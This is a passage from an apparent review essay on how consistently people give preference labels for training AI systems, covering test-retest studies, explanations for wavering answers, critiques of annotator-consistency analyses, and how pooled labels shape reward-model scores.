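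Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across pairs. This corresponds to test-retest agreement of roughly 70% to 90% if people varied about as much as in Boerstler and colleagues' study. The larger sample therefore broadly confirms the earlier result, though the harder pairs may have been even less stable.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each session and measured how much the models agreed beyond chance. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, but the correlation was very weak (−0.12, which the paper's text mistakenly calls positive). If people's priorities had been drifting steadily, models from the first and last sessions should have differed much more than models from sessions two days apart. Most of the disagreement was apparently there after two days, which suggests fitting error and wavering more than a gradual change of mind. A gap of eight days is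 too short to say much about slower changes.

The researchers then divided participants at the median on each measure:

| | Session models more stable | Session models less stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated answers more stable** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Repeated answers less stable** | 55 people | 153 people |

The paper splits the sample at the median, so about half the participants would count as "unstable" however consistent everyone was. Its measure of model stability may also be flawed. As defined in the paper, the measure adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so someone who stopped after three sessions has fewer terms in the sum than someone who finished all five. Unless the analysis adjusted for this, people who dropped out early would look less stable even if their answers were just as consistent.

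Still, people with more stable answers relied increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them, while people who were less stable on both measures used many features and kept changing the weights. Part of the paper's evidence for the changing weights is a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the running total of shifts in weights. But that total can only go up, so some positive correlation was inevitable. The more informative result is that this group's total was high compared with the other groups'.

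Less stable people were also harder to predict. The researchers trained a neural version of the Bradley-Terry model for each person on 80% of their answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were less stable on both measures than for people who were more stable on both. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2, a small early language model, on everybody's answers together. Its error rates differed by only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual models in all four stability groups.

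A 16-point difference is large, but it does not show that these people's values had changed. As the accuracy limit in the previous section implies, no fixed prediction can match all the answers of someone who answers the same question differently at different times. People who weigh many features are also harder to model from a few hundred answers, even if their answers never change.

A better test of change is whether a model's predictions get worse as its training data gets older. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased significantly with the number of questions since training in three cases out of four, but the increase was small. In the regression for models trained on the first session, assuming its logarithms are natural, the error rate rose from about 27% after ten further questions to about 31%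 after 240. For the most stable group, it rose from about 15% to 17%. Error rates differed much more between the two groups than they rose with the age of the training data.

### Preferences between chatbot replies

The task in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is closer than kidney allocation to choosing between a blunt reply and a consoling one. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of chatbot replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one reply in each pair used personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

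Participants preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had originally called one reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers had selected pairs in which the personal information made a substantial difference, so the replies were not near-duplicates.

These figures are very uncertain because there were so few comparisons. If all 75 were independent, the 95% interval would be about 57% to 77% for overall agreement and about 41% to 75% for slight preferences. The second interval includes the 50% expected from random answers. The true intervals are wider because only ten people supplied all the answers, and one or two erratic participants could have shifted the result. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, although it fits the pattern in the kidney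 studies.

The scoring also makes people look somewhat less consistent than a forced choice would. Participants could answer "about the same", and did so in 18% of the judgements kept from the main study. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" would count as a mismatch, even though they had not reversed their preference.

Because slight preferences were so inconsistent, the researchers kept only the strong ones for their reward model, which left 291 pairs. The model predicted 72.8% of these correctly. Dropping the slight preferences is a reasonable way to get cleaner labels, but the accuracy figure applies only to cases in which people felt strongly. A chatbot in everyday use also has to choose between replies when the user has only a slight preference, and the retest offers developers little guidance for those cases.

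People answer consistently on some tasks that involve comparing replies. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two replies were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. The paper reports high stability. To check attention, it also included pairs of identical replies, which received the top similarity score in all 16 judgements in the first round and 15 of 16 in the second. These answers may have been more stable because judging similarity doesn't require people to decide what they want.

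Existing RLHF datasets are hard to use for a larger retest. Ghafouri and colleagues call for such checks, but their evidence comes from annotators' ratings of similar prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. An annotator who rates two similar prompts differently may be inconsistent or may have noticed a difference that matters.

### Larger samples and longer gaps

Much larger retests exist for survey questions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports one in which 1,052 US adults answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. When they answered the same questions two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

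This is almost identical to the result for controversial kidney pairs, but many of the survey questions had more than two options, so random guessing would have matched a participant's answer only 35% of the time, compared with 50% for a choice between two patients. After correcting for guessing with the same formula as Cohen's kappa, the survey answers score 0.68 and the controversial kidney pairs about 0.56 to 0.64.

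*Twin-2K-500* is larger still. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes it as a dataset of 2,058 US participants who answered questions in four waves, the last of which repeated 17 tasks from the earlier ones. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports average test-retest accuracy of 81.72%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it includes partial credit on numerical questions. An answer of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 counts as 90% accurate if the person said 70 the first time. Two random answers on such a scale would score 67% on average.

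An older study of moral judgement had similar results to the kidney research. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked participants three times, six to eight days apart, about the same sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8–20% of participants changed sides on whether the sacrifice was right.

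| Study | What people judged | People | Time between answers | Two answers match | Score after allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, Study Two | Uncontroversial kidney pairs | 52 | Up to two weeks | 98–99% | 0.96–0.98 |
| Boerstler and colleagues, Study Two | Controversial kidney pairs | 52 | Up to two weeks | About 78–82% | 0.56–0.64 |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney pairs of varying difficulty | 404 | Up to about eight days | Roughly 70–90% | 0.4–0.8 |
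| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Chatbot replies | 10 | Three days | 68% | 0.36 |
| Park and colleagues | Survey questions | 1,052 | Two weeks | 79.5% | 0.68 |

None of these people waited longer than about two weeks between sessions. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) covers a much longer period, but its only reader is Shvets, who also designed the scheme. Shvets divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "disruption". Shvets did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart.

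The expert was much more consistent about where segments began than about what function each one served. Cohen's kappa between readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for segment boundaries, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for functions. For about a third of the text, the expert chose a different function in each of the three readings. An expert applying a familiar scheme to the same text could evidently disagree with their own earlier reading more than most developers would accept between two annotators.

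The low kappa exaggerates the change, though. In two of the three myths, the readings contained much the same sequence of functions, but the functions often started one step earlier or later. Kappa counts every line in the shifted stretch as a disagreement, even if the reader understood the story in almost the same way. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing a test for it, so it needs confirmation from other readers. One person's data also can't show how much of the instability came from the long gap and how much from the difficulty of the task. Shvets suggests a retest after a short interval to separate them.

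Clearer categories seem to help people give the same answer twice. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (Kuzman and Ljubešić, 2024), an annotator sorted 339 news articles by topic twice. The annotator's two sets of labels agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.796, compared with 0.728 between two annotators. GPT-4o was more consistent, scoring 0.934 when it repeated the task, but its agreement with the two annotators was 0.693 and 0.752, about the same as their agreement with each other.

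For political opinions, evidence on longer gaps goes back to Converse's work in 1964. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, he found that people's answers to the same question months apart were so weakly correlated on several issues that they seemed almost random. Preferences between chatbot replies may be more stable over months, because two concrete replies are easier to judge than an abstract policy, but the two-week figures don't rule out the same instability.

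### Who came back, and what was at stake

Dropout probably makes people look more consistent than they are. Boerstler and colleagues analysed data from 63% of their recruits in each study, excluding those who gave fewer than half of the requested answers. In Keswani and colleagues' study, only about a third of those who passed the attention checks contributed three valid sessions, and about one in nine completed all five. People who keep returning to judge hypothetical kidney patients are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, and may answer more carefully. Neither study can confirm this, because people who left after one session gave no second set of answers to compare.

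Data cleaning may also have made people look more consistent than they were. Both teams removed unusually slow answers, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (on one controversial pair, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). The removed answers could therefore have included a disproportionate number of reversals. Repetition may have inflated consistency too, since participants in Study Two saw the same six pairs up to twenty times, and some may have recognised them despite the shuffling.

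Boredom could instead have made people's answers less stable. Judging 600 pairs of fictional patients is tedious, and the answers don't affect who gets a kidney. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' or patients' answers might be more or less stable. Someone who has to live with a decision might think harder about it and stick to their answer.

People can be inconsistent even when real money is at stake. Park and colleagues also had participants play economic games for money, such as deciding how much to share with another person, and repeat them two weeks later. Participants' later choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average on the researchers' error scale. That was only modestly smaller than the 0.27 error of an AI simulation that predicted the original choices from only demographic details such as age, gender and politics.

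## Why the same person answers differently

Ruth picked the blunt reply on Monday and the consoling one on Thursday. At least five things could explain the switch, and each implies something different about how she would answer if the developer kept asking.

| Explanation | What happened to Ruth | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Random error near indifference | She finds the replies about equally good, so small influences tip her either way | Reversals are common on close calls and rare when one reply is clearly better |
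| No opinion | She has no view on the matter and answered because the task required it | Her answers don't fit her answers to related questions, and she would take a "don't know" option |
| Constructed preference | She formed a view on the spot from whatever came to mind | Rewording the question moves her answer in a predictable direction |
| Deliberate variation | She wants the chatbot to give each reply some of the time | She varies even when she remembers her last answer |
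| Change of mind | Something persuaded her between sessions | She switches once and stays switched |

### Close calls and slips

Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversals become rarer as the gap between two scores grows, from half of all repeats at a gap of 0 to 9% at a gap of 3. Slips of the finger would cause reversals however large the gap. If people answered at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, even someone with an overwhelming preference would reverse themselves on nearly 10% of repeats.

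Slips can't be the main cause in the kidney studies, where people rarely contradicted themselves unless the choice was controversial. This pattern fits random error near indifference, but it also fits people making up their minds afresh each time, because on easy questions every consideration that came to mind would favour the same answer.

### No opinion, or a badly measured one

Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) introduced the term non-attitude for an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The answers don't predict behaviour or correlate with related attitudes, and many disappear when a survey offers a "don't know" option. Well-informed people also give them on questions they have never considered.

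Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that measurement error can produce the same instability. A person may have a steady opinion on housing policy, for example, but a vague question with a few answer boxes will measure it badly, and differently each time.

This dispute is hard to settle because very different populations can produce the same correlations between surveys. Suppose that in one population, 40% of people always give the same answer on a numerical scale and 60% answer at random. In another, everyone has a steady opinion, but random error makes up 60% of the variance in their answers. If the averages and spreads are otherwise the same, answers from two surveys correlate at 0.4 in both populations, however far apart the surveys are. Averaging ten similar questions doesn't distinguish the populations either, because the correlation rises to 0.87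 in both if people with steady opinions apply them to all ten questions.

In the first population, some people never change their answers, while others have no opinion and change constantly. A developer should stop using labels from the people who have no opinion. In the second population, everyone varies to a similar degree, so the developer should keep everybody and ask better questions. To find out which population they have, developers need to ask each person the same question several times and look at each person's answers separately. The participants in the kidney studies fit neither description neatly, since some never varied, a few split their answers almost evenly, and many were in between.

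### Preferences formed during the question

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people can rank two bets one way when they choose between them and the other way when they put a price on each. Suppose a safe bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and a long shot offers a 10% chance of $90. Both are worth $9 on average. A person may well choose the safe bet, but when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each, they may say $8 for the safe bet and $12 for the long shot.

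These answers contradict each other. If the prices are right, the safe bet is worth $8 to the person and the long shot is worth $12. But they chose the safe bet, which amounts to preferring $8 to $12. The usual explanation is that people setting a price start from the prize, because it is also in dollars, and don't adjust enough for the low chance of winning it. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning. Random error alone would produce about as many reversals in the opposite direction, but most go this way.

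The same problem could affect chatbot labels. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries score chatbot replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". One reason they gave for using scores is that researchers can convert scores into rankings but can't convert rankings into scores. But if people weigh things differently when they score than when they choose, the converted ranking may differ from the one they would have given in a direct comparison.

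Framing changes people's answers by describing the same facts differently. A treatment with a 90% survival rate also has a 10% mortality rate, yet the two descriptions lead people to different choices. The survival rate draws attention to the people who live and the mortality rate to those who die, and people give more weight to whichever outcome they have in mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a model by the political scientist Zaller that explains how this could happen. In this model, people have a collection of considerations instead of a single attitude, and answer from the ones that are salient at that moment. Suppose Ruth has ten considerations about the exam replies, six in favour of bluntness and four in favour of consolation. If she thinks of three at random and goes with the majority, she picks the blunt reply 67% of the time. Now suppose the developer rewords the question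 so that it always reminds her of one consideration in favour of consolation. If she thinks of two others at random from the remaining nine, she picks the blunt reply only 42% of the time, so her usual answer changes even though her considerations are the same.

As long as the wording stays the same, her answers look exactly like those of a Bradley-Terry chooser with a gap of about 0.7, so repeating the question would not reveal that she was constructing her preference. The developer would have to change the wording and see whether her answers changed.

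### Varying on purpose

Ruth may also have switched deliberately. If she thinks a chatbot should sometimes be blunt and sometimes gentle, but has to pick one, she could express that view by splitting her votes.

Researchers who study repeated choices usually space out the repeats and treat any change as error. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, also repeated questions several times in a row and told subjects about the repetition. The subjects could hardly have forgotten their previous answer or learned anything new in between. A large majority still changed their answer to at least one of these questions.

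Under standard expected utility theory, people have no reason to vary their answers to a repeated question on purpose. Suppose one of Ruth's answers will be drawn at random to count, and she values the two options at 10 and 8. Choosing the better one every time gives her 10, while splitting her answers evenly gives her 9 on average. Mixing is no worse for her only if she values the options equally. Someone who mixes on purpose therefore either is indifferent between the options or cares about the mixture itself, perhaps as a hedge against regretting a single choice. Some subjects may also have taken the repetition as a hint that their first answer was wrong, or may have been bored.

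The order of the answers can sometimes reveal deliberate variation. If a person chooses between two replies independently each time, consecutive answers differ at most half the time. But someone who wants an even split and remembers their last answer can alternate, so that consecutive answers differ nearly every time. A system trained to maximise a learned score will always give the more popular reply, even if the person split their votes on purpose because they wanted a mix.

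### Changing one's mind

Labelling itself can change how people label. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues where someone pressures an adolescent. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks labelling about 175 others, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch.

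On average, annotators kept about 65% of their labels for each technique. Krippendorff's alpha between a person's two rounds averaged 0.44, compared with 0.32 to 0.33 between different people. Experts were more self-consistent (0.51) than the other annotators (0.39).

Some of the changes had a clear direction. Annotators assigned almost the same total number of labels in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but they used "labeling" 46% more often in the second round and "liking" 25% less. Random error should move labels in both directions and leave each technique's total roughly unchanged, so these shifts suggest that annotators had learned to draw the distinction differently.

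These shifts explain only a small part of the instability, though. If annotators dropped about 35% of their original labels, they dropped about 640, and the three most common substitutions account for only 36 of those. The rest may include many rarer shifts with a consistent direction, but much of it could be annotators wavering.

Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as growing competence. Annotators became faster and more certain, and a language model given 30 examples from the second round predicted the labels on the other dialogues slightly better than one given examples from the first (0.536 against 0.521 on a measure of overlap). However, the same annotators supplied the labels used for this test. They produced both the test labels and the second-round labels after a session in which the researchers answered their questions about the task, and the first-round labels before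 it. The improvement may therefore show that the annotators had settled into shared habits, whether or not those habits were more accurate.

Learning to recognise a technique is also different from changing one's values. Two rounds can't show that a change will last, because someone who switched in the second round might have switched back in a third.

### Inconsistent ratings in two alignment datasets

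Ghafouri and colleagues tried to identify the causes of inconsistency in existing RLHF data. They distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes, constructed preferences and measurement artefacts, such as scores from someone who misunderstood the task. They propose treating low test-retest agreement as the sign of a non-attitude, which a developer should exclude or give less weight. But a rater may also waver because two replies are about equally good. The procedure would then exclude or down-weight her answers, even though they are good evidence that the replies are close in quality.

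Some annotators scored two similar prompts at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, this was true of 136 pairs, or 19.9% of the similar pairs found. In *PluriHarms*, a dataset from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), 100 people rated 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). There, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings for similar prompts, or 35.7%, were at least 15 points apart.

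Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the replies were identical in only 65. In about half the pairs, the annotator had given different scores to different replies, as a careful annotator often should. The rate is 54.9% instead of 19.9% in an appendix that uses a wider pool of PRISM pairs, so it depends heavily on which pairs the researchers compare.

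The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. The researchers considered only three of its seven pairs of prompts equivalent. For the other four, one researcher decided which prompt should seem worse, such as a request for pupils' personal details compared with a question about how a school records grades. In the paper's appendix, a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction counts as a consistent answer. The appendix's percentages imply that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of answers had such a gap. A stricter count in the same paper gives 78 inconsistent pairs out of 673 (11.6%). Of these, 47 had gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, and 31 had gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction.

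The equivalent pairs offer some evidence of framing. Two of the prompts ask, in different technical terms, how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One annotator scored them 100 and 0, and the average scores were 80 and 65. A wording effect should shift the average in this way, although some annotators may have read the second prompt as a more innocent engineering question. Another pair asks how to find weaknesses in software. More than a fifth of annotators scored these two prompts over 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only one point. Scores moved about equally in both directions, as they would with random error. To separate wording effects from random error, we would need to know how much people's scores change when they rate the same prompt twice, but PluriHarms annotators rated each prompt once.

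### Forty-four contradictions

To test consistency directly, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which one person had given the same reply from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as measurement artefacts and one (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference.

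The non-attitudes include the greeting that one annotator scored 10, 50 and 100. In an example of a constructed preference, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Perhaps the reply seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. In one of the artefacts, an annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a chatbot reply that only repeated the user's question.

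The 57% figure can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among RLHF labels, or even among unstable ones. The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that the sample can't provide base rates. The greeting alone can make three pairs, since scores of 10, 50 and 100 are all at least 40 points apart.

The researchers also classified the cases themselves, coding each by the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether there were competing ways to judge the reply, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They describe the final step as interpretive and report no check of whether two coders would agree. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and they treat this as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But generic content was one of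 their reasons for classifying a case as a non-attitude, so a strong association was almost inevitable.

Some of these contradictions may come from how PRISM collected its scores. Participants scored up to four replies to their opening prompt, so the same greeting could score higher beside three poor replies than beside three better ones. Later in a conversation, they scored two replies from the same model. For a simple greeting or a thank-you, these could easily be identical, and a participant might still have moved the sliders apart because the task seemed to call for a comparison. Even scores from different conversations weren't necessarily from different days, since the whole task took 70 minutes on average. Kirk and colleagues warn that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores because it is harder to use than a simple choice.

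### Could it just be noise or inattention?

One objection to the taxonomy is that reward models already allow for noise and could be extended to handle these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic, but argue that the problems are systematic, so researchers first need to know what patterns to model. This is convincing for framing, because a wording that pushes everybody the same way won't cancel out however many labels the developer collects. It is less convincing for non-attitudes. If 60% of annotators answer at random and the other 40% all prefer the blunt reply, the blunt reply will win 70% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry gap will be about 0.85, which is much too small, but the right reply will still score higher.

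Another objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention. The researchers point out that Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed attention checks, and that those who remained rated clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and clearly benign ones 7. The three checks alone can't rule out occasional inattention, because someone who stopped reading on one prompt in twenty would pass all of them 86% of the time.

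The third equivalent pair, two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, provides a better argument. Only 5% of annotators scored these questions more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% and 24% for the two technical pairs. Inattention should affect all three pairs about equally, so it probably doesn't explain most of the large gaps on the technical pairs. For PRISM, however, the researchers' reply relies on a link between generic content and non-attitudes that their own coding largely created.

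### Strict annotators and the top of the scale

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". According to their appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The first count is 11.3% of the 150 prompts, and the reported 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

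Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so some verdicts would have changed even if the researchers had removed half the annotators at random. The number of reversals therefore needs to be compared with the number that removing a random half would produce.

"Inconsistent" also has a different meaning here. The researchers had no repeated prompts, so they grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's scores drawn at random. A low ratio counts as consistent. But the prompts within a theme range from mild to severe, so an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them will have a higher ratio than one who gives them all the same score.

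People with low ratios gave scores about 13 points higher on average, and across annotators the ratio and the average score correlated at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. The scale's upper limit could produce the same pattern, because someone who finds nearly everything very harmful can't give a score above 100.

Dividing by each person's own variance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A lenient annotator might rate five themes with five prompts each. She scores the prompts in each of four serious themes 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and those in one mild theme 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A strict annotator sees the same differences but scores everything 40 points higher, up to the maximum of 100, so his scores in each serious theme are 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The average variance within a theme, divided by the annotator's overall variance,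 is 0.53 for her and 0.36 for him. He therefore appears more consistent, although neither has contradicted themselves.

This example doesn't show that the ceiling explains the whole correlation. The effect depends on how many themes score near the top of the scale, and it would largely disappear if there were equal numbers of serious and mild themes. But it would be unwise to remove lenient annotators as unreliable until someone reruns the analysis with repeated prompts, or with prompts that even strict annotators score well below 100.

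### Telling the explanations apart

Repeated choices can rule out some of the five explanations. If reversals are much more common on close calls than on easy ones, slips are not the main cause. If someone's consecutive answers differ much more than half the time, they are probably alternating on purpose. A lasting change of mind should show up in the order of the answers. Suppose Ruth answers in six sessions and picks each reply three times. Only two of the 20 possible orders involve a single switch, so someone who was only wavering would produce one of these about 10% of the time. A single switch is therefore weak evidence that Ruth changed her mind, but if most people who split three against three switched only once, that would be strong evidence of real change.

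Researchers also need both short and long gaps between sessions to tell wavering from real change. Wavering produces about as many reversals after two days as after six months, while real change produces more as time passes.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that this would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank people by reliability. If a person matches their earlier answer on 16 of 20 repeats, their true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to over 90%.

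Repeating the question won't distinguish indifference, no opinion and a constructed preference, because all three can produce the same unpredictable mixture of answers. The developer has to change the question. Adding something clearly useful to the blunt reply, such as the date of the next exam, should lead someone who was indifferent to choose it, but may make no difference to someone with no opinion. A "don't know" option and related questions would also help to identify people with no opinion. Rewording the question tests whether a preference is constructed, provided that some annotators see the original wording twice, so that the developer knows how much answers vary when the wording stays the same.

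Deliberate variation can be hard to detect from choices alone, because someone who wants a mixture may not alternate regularly. Asking for reasons helps. Ruth might say that she wants the chatbot to use both styles, or that on Thursday she pictured a student who was close to tears. People can make up reasons on the spot, just as they make up preferences, so the developer should check the reasons against further choices. If Ruth's second explanation is right, she should favour the consoling reply whenever the student sounds upset and the blunt one otherwise.

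## What happens when labels from different people are pooled

Developers generally train a system on labels from many people, which they usually pool by taking the majority's answer or by fitting one set of scores to everybody's choices. The method of pooling hardly matters when people mostly agree, but people often disagree on questions about values.

### How much people disagree

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 Americans how strongly posts from X expressed each of the psychologist Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as humility, caring and tradition. Each person rated 30 posts from 0 to 6 on every value, and together they covered 5,211 posts. The researchers then ranked the values by each person's ratings of a post. The correlation between two people's rankings averaged only 0.201, even though everyone had completed training on what the values meant.

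This correlation understates how much people agree. If one person sees only humility in a post and another sees only caring, they agree that the other 17 values are absent, yet the correlation is slightly negative. The calculation also excluded posts in which neither person saw any values, although they agreed perfectly on those. The average difference between a person's rating and the mean of the other raters was 1.1 points, ranging from 0.4 for personal security to 1.6 for humility and caring.

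Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than non-experts do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087, for how clear a reply was about the chatbot's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Even the average of the three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56.

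Part of this comes from differences in strictness, which this version of the statistic counts as disagreement. On the chatbot's limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 96% of the replies that a colleague had given a 4. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, but differences in strictness alone can also make alpha negative. If one rater gives every reply a 2 and another gives every reply a 4, alpha is close to −1, even though neither rater ranked any reply above another.

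Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public preference datasets of everyday chatbot replies. Fewer than a quarter of these disagreements came from error alone. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, a dataset in which three people label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. These percentages depend on how many people label each item. If one in ten people would dissent on any given item, a panel of three would split 27% of the time and a panel of five 41%.

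Neither the value ratings nor the psychiatrists' scores include repeat judgments by the same person. Some of the disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals whose own answers would have changed a week later.

### Different values, beliefs and readings

Suppose a student has failed an exam, and Omar prefers the blunt reply while a colleague prefers the consoling one. They may want different things for the student, with Omar caring more about the next result and his colleague more about how the student feels tonight. Or they may want the same thing, but Omar thinks bluntness makes students study and his colleague thinks it makes them give up. Or they may interpret the word "helpful" differently.

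Beliefs about the system can divide people too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A labeller who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer the short road, while one who expects mistakes should prefer the long one. In the paper's simplified version, the risky option leads to a gain or loss of 10, depending on what the system does next, and the safe option leads to 0. If the system makes the wrong move with probability $p$, the risky option has an expected value of $10 - 20p$. A labeller who puts $p$ at 0.4 values it at 2, and one who puts $p$ at 0.6 values it at −2, so they give opposite labels even though they want the same outcome. In the paper's human study, simple interventions that changed people's beliefs about a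 system's abilities also changed their preferences.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of people reading the same question differently. Two people who agree on every historical fact may still give different years for Malaysia's independence. One may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and the other 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

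The psychiatrists' dispute over the chatbot's limits is harder to classify. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist reported giving high scores only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A more lenient colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this a genuine value disagreement, but the two psychiatrists could also have read the same rubric differently. The interviews also contain factual beliefs. One psychiatrist worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat and not try again, which is a testable prediction.

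Jafari and colleagues also call the strict psychiatrist internally consistent, because this person scored the replies low for quality and high for harm. However, they say in one place that 5 is the best score on every factor, and in another they treat high harm scores as meaning more harm. If 5 was the best score, the strict psychiatrist found the replies less harmful than the others did, and the argument for a single coherent outlook is much weaker.

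A developer can separate these sources of disagreement by changing one thing at a time. To test whether people read the rubric differently, the developer can ask narrower questions. If the psychiatrists agree on whether the AI identifies itself as an AI in each reply, but still disagree on whether it should, the wording of the rubric was not the main problem. To test for different beliefs, the developer can give everyone the same evidence about how students respond to each kind of reply and see whether their labels converge. Disagreement that remains after both tests is more likely to be about values, especially if a separate measure of people's values predicts it.

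Epstein and colleagues found some evidence of this last kind. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly participants held the value predicted how readily they saw it in posts; chance alone would produce about one such result. Participants were judging what a post expressed, not whether they approved of it, so their values apparently affected how they read the posts. The sources are therefore not always separate.

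Annotators may also disagree because some of them make mistakes. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, and Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two people's highlights by dividing the number of words both marked by the number at least one of them marked. On posts that split annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive", the average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label. Most pairs had evidently noticed the same words, so careless reading is an unlikely explanation. Misclicks remain possible, because someone who clicked the wrong label would still have highlighted the right words.

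Forced choices can also exaggerate disagreement, because two people with different favourites may be content with either reply. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians mark each of three replies to a prompt as acceptable or not. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority of the three people judging them. The researchers connect this to Malaysia's many cultural perspectives, but participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting that share at random would have given the same result on about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure shows that participants were lenient, and their written reasons are better evidence of distinct perspectives.

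### What one score recovers from a mixed crowd

A standard reward model gives each reply one score, whatever the cause of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what this score represents when hidden context affects the labels. They assume unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any option any score. The fitted scores then rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule:

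$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

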